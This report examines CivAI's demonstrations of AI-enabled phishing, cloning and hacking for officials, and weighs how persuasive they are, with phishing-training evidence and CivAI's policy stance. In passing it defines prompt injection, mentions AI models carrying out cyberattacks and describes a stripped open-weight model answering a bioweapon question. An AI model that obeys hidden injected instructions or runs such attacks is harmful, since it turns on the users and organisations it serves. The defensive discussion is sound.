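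AI also helps people fix software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos to secure important software, and they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a program that gives vetted security professionals access to strong models with fewer restrictions, while the public versions block most security work. The reasoning is that attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds flaws, so access should depend on who is asking.

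Small organisations get the best defensive tools late. AI companies now decide which defenders get them, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes, and a town clerk's office is unlikely to apply. Such an office benefits mainly when a supplier fixes its software or a larger organisation passes on a warning. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Glasswing partners are now allowed to share their findings with community and regional banks outside the programme. In October Anthropic (2026) began offering free scans to open-source projects, whose code most software depends on, but acknowledged that the discoveries so far had not reduced the risk enough. Someone still has to fix each flaw, and then every user has to install the fix. Microsoft's July security update alone covered a record 622 vulnerabilities,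 according to CyberScoop.

### CivAI's advice to local governments

Most of CivAI's advice to cities would have been sound before AI: strong passwords, multi-factor authentication, training against phishing, reliable backups, automatic updates and giving each employee access only to what the job requires. Cities can follow it without settling how much of the 2025 campaign Claude carried out. The newer advice is to consider regular tests in which AI tries to break into the city's systems, and to guard against prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document to hijack an AI assistant that reads it. CivAI recommends screening what these assistants take in and limiting the data they can reach and the actions they can take.

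At the July briefing, Hiregowdara urged city security teams to use AI for defence and to bring in outside experts where they need them. Asked about insurance, he said that cyber and ransomware cover can be sensible for cities that can afford it. Backups would help a court like Cleveland's get running again after criminals lock its files, but they would not help the hospital in his demonstration, where the intruder had already read the patients' records. Of the measures on CivAI's list, prompt updates and tight limits on access are more useful against that kind of theft.

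## How officials, journalists and security experts responded

The published reactions to CivAI's demonstrations are almost all favourable, and most come from people who helped to put them on. The main exception is Ian Krietzberg, a reporter whom the founders phished and cloned in February 2024. He had been writing about AI for months, and in an article carried by the Hermiston Herald he wrote that none of the information was new to him. The demonstration still had "the desired effect". More than once he stopped laughing and fell silent. He thought first of fake sources and stories that could damage him as a journalist, then of scam calls to his family in his own voice, and then of what his younger cousins might face at school.

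Krietzberg was also the least impressed with the quality. He wrote that a little scrutiny was enough to see the flaws in the fake images and news articles, but that social media is a poor place for scrutiny. A parent shown a fake picture of a son behind bars probably wouldn't examine it closely either.

Josh Lowenthal, the California assemblymember who let CivAI clone his face and voice in May 2025, told Pluribus News that the presentation was "a wake-up call for policymakers" and that regulation was falling far behind the technology. He found the clones "strikingly accurate". Lowenthal is a technology entrepreneur who sits on the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, and he had volunteered, so he was presumably not sceptical to begin with. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and Common Cause California sponsored the event.

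Michael Moore, chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, praised the demonstration. CivAI gave him its training tool, and he shared it with election officials in the state's 15 counties and with three or four other secretary of state offices. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," he said, and he reported that many more people now told him they understood the threat. His decision to use colleagues' time on the tool is stronger evidence that he valued it than his praise is. But his account of its effect relies on what people told him after seeing it, and people often say such things after a good presentation.

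In October 2025 Brian Cute, interim chief executive of the Global Cyber Alliance, presented CivAI's phishing demonstration at a Mastercard summit in Kuala Lumpur. The audience watched the system write an email far faster than anyone could type. Afterwards one attendee said there was less "shame on the victim" now, because it is less reasonable to expect people to see through such messages. This account comes from an article that CivAI and the Global Cyber Alliance wrote together, which does not name the attendee. Because the two partners were describing their own event, they were unlikely to include an unfavorable reaction.

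City officials at the July 2026 briefing called the challenge urgent and daunting, according to the Strong Cities Network, which hosted it. Staff of the Los Angeles Public Library said they were receiving more public records requests and complaints that seemed to be AI-generated.

Journalists have increasingly used CivAI as a source of comment. All six entries for November 2026 on CivAI's press list are for comments on AI and technology news, including security flaws and chip exports, and none describes a demonstration. Reporters who quote such comments are relying on CivAI's judgement rather than describing what they saw the software do.

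### Scepticism from security experts

Direct published criticism of CivAI's demonstrations is hard to find, although security experts have argued at length with Anthropic over its reports of AI-run attacks. This may be because CivAI shows its stronger cybercrime demonstrations only in private. Experts may also have little to dispute in a working demonstration, since hardly anyone in the field doubts that AI can write a phishing email.

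Many people are skeptical about AI cybercrime in general. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* quotes Chester Wisniewski, a field security chief at the cybersecurity company Sophos, who thinks AI mostly increases the number of attacks. He says it "broadens the head of the arrow" without sharpening its tip, and that criminals can now produce thousands of attacks in an hour.

Wisniewski was not talking about CivAI, but he agrees with much of its argument. Hansen says AI gives attackers speed, scale and specificity. Wisniewski accepts the first two but seems less convinced of the third. He does say that AI is very good at matching a target's dialect, such as European rather than Brazilian Portuguese, which looks like a small gain in specificity. The magazine's reporter sees a larger gain, and cites the engineering group Arup, where an employee sent $25 million to accounts in Hong Kong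 after a video meeting in which everyone else on the call was a deepfake.

The article is mainly about Xanthorox, an AI tool that its anonymous maker rents out for cybercrime. The only evidence of how well it works is the maker's word and his screen recordings. In one recording, the tool answers a question about building a nuclear weapon with information that has long been in textbooks, which the magazine calls an advertising stunt. CivAI's demonstrations are far more trustworthy because they run live and nobody is selling the tool to criminals. Still, the recording shows that an alarming demonstration can leave out the hard part of a crime, such as getting the material for a nuclear weapon or, often, getting the money in a phishing scam.

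### What a demonstration can prove

Hansen argues that demonstrations can work where reports have failed. He told Krietzberg that policymakers have heard "a bajillion times" that AI helps criminals, but that an attack "hits qualitatively differently" when it is personal and interactive. He called this experience "not falsifiable", presumably meaning that nobody can dismiss it as a trick. The idea appeared on an older version of CivAI's home page under the heading "Seeing Is Believing".

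A demonstration supports some beliefs more strongly than others. A hypothetical legislator might think there is a 50% chance that software can write a tailored phishing email from a public profile, and a 20% chance that emails written this way already cause most phishing losses in her state. The second claim can be true only if the first is. After a demonstration, she should be practically certain of the first claim and raise her estimate of the second to 40% (0.2 divided by 0.5), because she has ruled out one way for it to be false.

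If she already accepted that software could do this, the demonstration shouldn't change her 20% estimate. CivAI would have shown her the same working software whether such losses were common or rare, so watching it work can't help her tell which.

Krietzberg was close to this second case, since he already knew the facts and still came out shaken. Perhaps he hadn't given them their due weight, as a smoker can know about lung cancer without taking it seriously enough, and the demonstration corrected that. Or perhaps seeing himself in prison clothes made the danger feel more common than anything he had learned could justify. People tend to judge how often something happens by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Both explanations could be true of the same person. Hansen says there is "almost always a pretty strong emotional impact", which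 fits either.

This problem is worse because the presenter chooses the case. Hansen chose the subpoena theme for Krietzberg, and Hiregowdara attacked a hospital site that he admitted was weaker than most city systems. A presenter has good reason not to show failed attempts, so the audience sees a success without learning how many attempts failed.

CivAI has decent answers to some of these doubts. In the public version of its phishing demonstration, the visitor names the target and the software works out the approach, so CivAI can't have picked a case that happens to work. A sceptic could try twenty names and count the clumsy emails, though this wouldn't show how many people the emails would fool. The components are also publicly available, so an engineer who suspects a trick can build a similar tool and check.

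The best reply concerns the demonstrations' aim. Hiregowdara told Pluribus News he hoped that lawmakers would act on the present state of the technology and not on "some outdated impression of it". One working example is enough to correct an outdated impression of what the technology can do. Someone who still expects phishing emails to be full of spelling mistakes would probably learn more from seeing a good one than from a table of click-through rates. If CivAI calls its evidence "incontrovertible" only in the sense that it shows what the technology can do, the word is fair.

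But CivAI's public phishing page goes further by predicting "a significant amplification in cybersecurity losses" below the demonstration. It also cites the statistics company Statista, which reports that phishing attacks worldwide more than doubled in the year after ChatGPT's release. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that AI wrote the additional messages. A visitor who has just watched software write a good phishing email could easily miss this. CivAI would do better to keep the demonstration further apart from the forecast, which is much easier to dispute.

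### Whether awareness changes behaviour

People can find a demonstration convincing without changing their behaviour. The closest large experiment tested ordinary phishing training, and its results give little cause for optimism. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked the link in a simulated phishing email saw a training page, while those in the control group saw an error page. The training pages were either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email the employee had just fallen for.

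Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, or 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of email mattered far more, as a few of the ten show:

| Subject of the simulated email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

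Training helped a good deal against an email that hardly anyone believed, but made almost no difference against the most effective one. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. If 10% of 20,000 untrained employees click on an email, the attacker has 2,000 openings. Training that lowers the click rate by the average 1.7 percentage points would leave 1,660.

This is partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. A compulsory annual course had no visible benefit either. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This comparison is less reliable than the randomised one, because it would miss any benefit that didn't fade with time.

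One result gives some support to CivAI's method. Among employees who received interactive training, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. Careful people may simply be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues point out that completing static training brought no such improvement, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because working through a set of questions takes more patience than pressing a button under some text. Advice about the particular email that had fooled someone did no consistently better than general advice. This slightly weakens Hansen's case for personalisation, but many of these employees closed the page before the advice could have had any effect.

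Several earlier studies in real organisations found that training reduced clicking, but Ho and colleagues point out that these studies did not compare randomly chosen trainees with an untrained control group. The earlier randomised trials are no more encouraging than the one in San Diego. In a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees, Lain and colleagues found that people who received training clicked more often than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for the next failure. Most of the benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists. A CivAI demonstration is at least a memorable reminder, but its effect may not last. In studies that used security quizzes, the improvement had gone after four or five months.

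None of this tests CivAI's briefings. An official at a live presentation is paying more attention than a nurse who clicks a link between patients and closes the page. CivAI also wants officials to make better decisions about AI and security, which a click-through rate doesn't measure. On its mission page, CivAI counts its briefings and names the outlets that have covered it, but gives no figures for what audiences did afterwards. It could easily collect some by briefing half the cities on a waiting list immediately and the rest six months later, then comparing how many in each half turned on multi-factor authentication during those six months.

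CivAI and the Global Cyber Alliance list phishing awareness among their recommended defences, but the San Diego trial suggests it belongs near the bottom of that list. The attendee in Kuala Lumpur had the right idea: if it is unreasonable to expect people to see through the email, the defences have to work after somebody has clicked.

### CivAI's policy positions

The founders said in May 2025 that they did not pitch specific policies to lawmakers, but they already favoured regulation. In February 2024, Hansen had told Krietzberg that there must be "higher-level, abstract restrictions" on how companies develop and release models. He thought it absurd to expect policymakers to predict what laboratories would produce and respond immediately, so he wanted rules that at least gave companies a reason to consider how people would use their products.

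CivAI's public positions have since become more specific. By its own summaries, it told NBC News in October 2025 that the United States needs an independent regulator to make sure AI companies prevent catastrophic misuse. In August 2026 it argued in the Wall Street Journal for policies on powerful open-weight models, under the headline "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster". In September it discussed on NBC why regulation was so urgent.

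MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a campaign that summer by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new industry association to defend open-weight models, and objects that the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently left these models out. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but that the government should review them like any others and ban those that fail. He rejects the argument that safety rules for open models are pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He illustrates that argument with an example from CivAI's Andrew Yoon, who asked an open-weight model without its safeguards a question about a biological weapon and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was correct.

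People can similarly draw opposite conclusions from the phishing demonstrations. If a criminal can assemble the tool from public parts, that might be a reason to restrict the next generation of parts, or to stop worrying about the parts already available and spend the money on login security and checks on bank transfers. The demonstrations are consistent with either response, and to that extent the founders' claim to offer education rather than policy holds up.

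The setting can still sway an audience toward one view. At the July 2026 briefing, Hiregowdara was followed by Adam Billen, co-executive director of Encode AI, an AI policy group. He presented recent state laws in California, New York and Illinois as responses to the risks CivAI had demonstrated, and said Encode AI gives legislators essentially the same briefing. The laws apply mainly to the largest AI developers, which must publish their safety plans, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers. In New York, a state agency also has an oversight role, and in Illinois, auditors check whether companies follow their plans. Billen acknowledged the laws' limits, including weak standards for the plans and regulators' limited power to stop an unsafe release.

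These laws are much more relevant to the break-in by OpenAI's models, which Hiregowdara had opened the session with, than to the attack on the hospital website. A published safety plan would not have fixed the flaw in that site. Billen's practical advice to the cities was to invest in their own cybersecurity, which does not require a new law on AI developers.

Strong Cities Network arranged the programme, so Billen's presence does not show that CivAI was lobbying. The 2026 op-ed also does not show that the founders misled anyone in 2025, when they were describing how they dealt with lawmakers. AI systems became much better at hacking between the two statements, which is a good reason for people who watch them closely to form firmer views. CivAI is also open about its view of AI developers in its mission statement. But "we don't pitch specific policies" no longer describes the organisation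 as a whole, and a host who invites CivAI to brief officials should tell them that.
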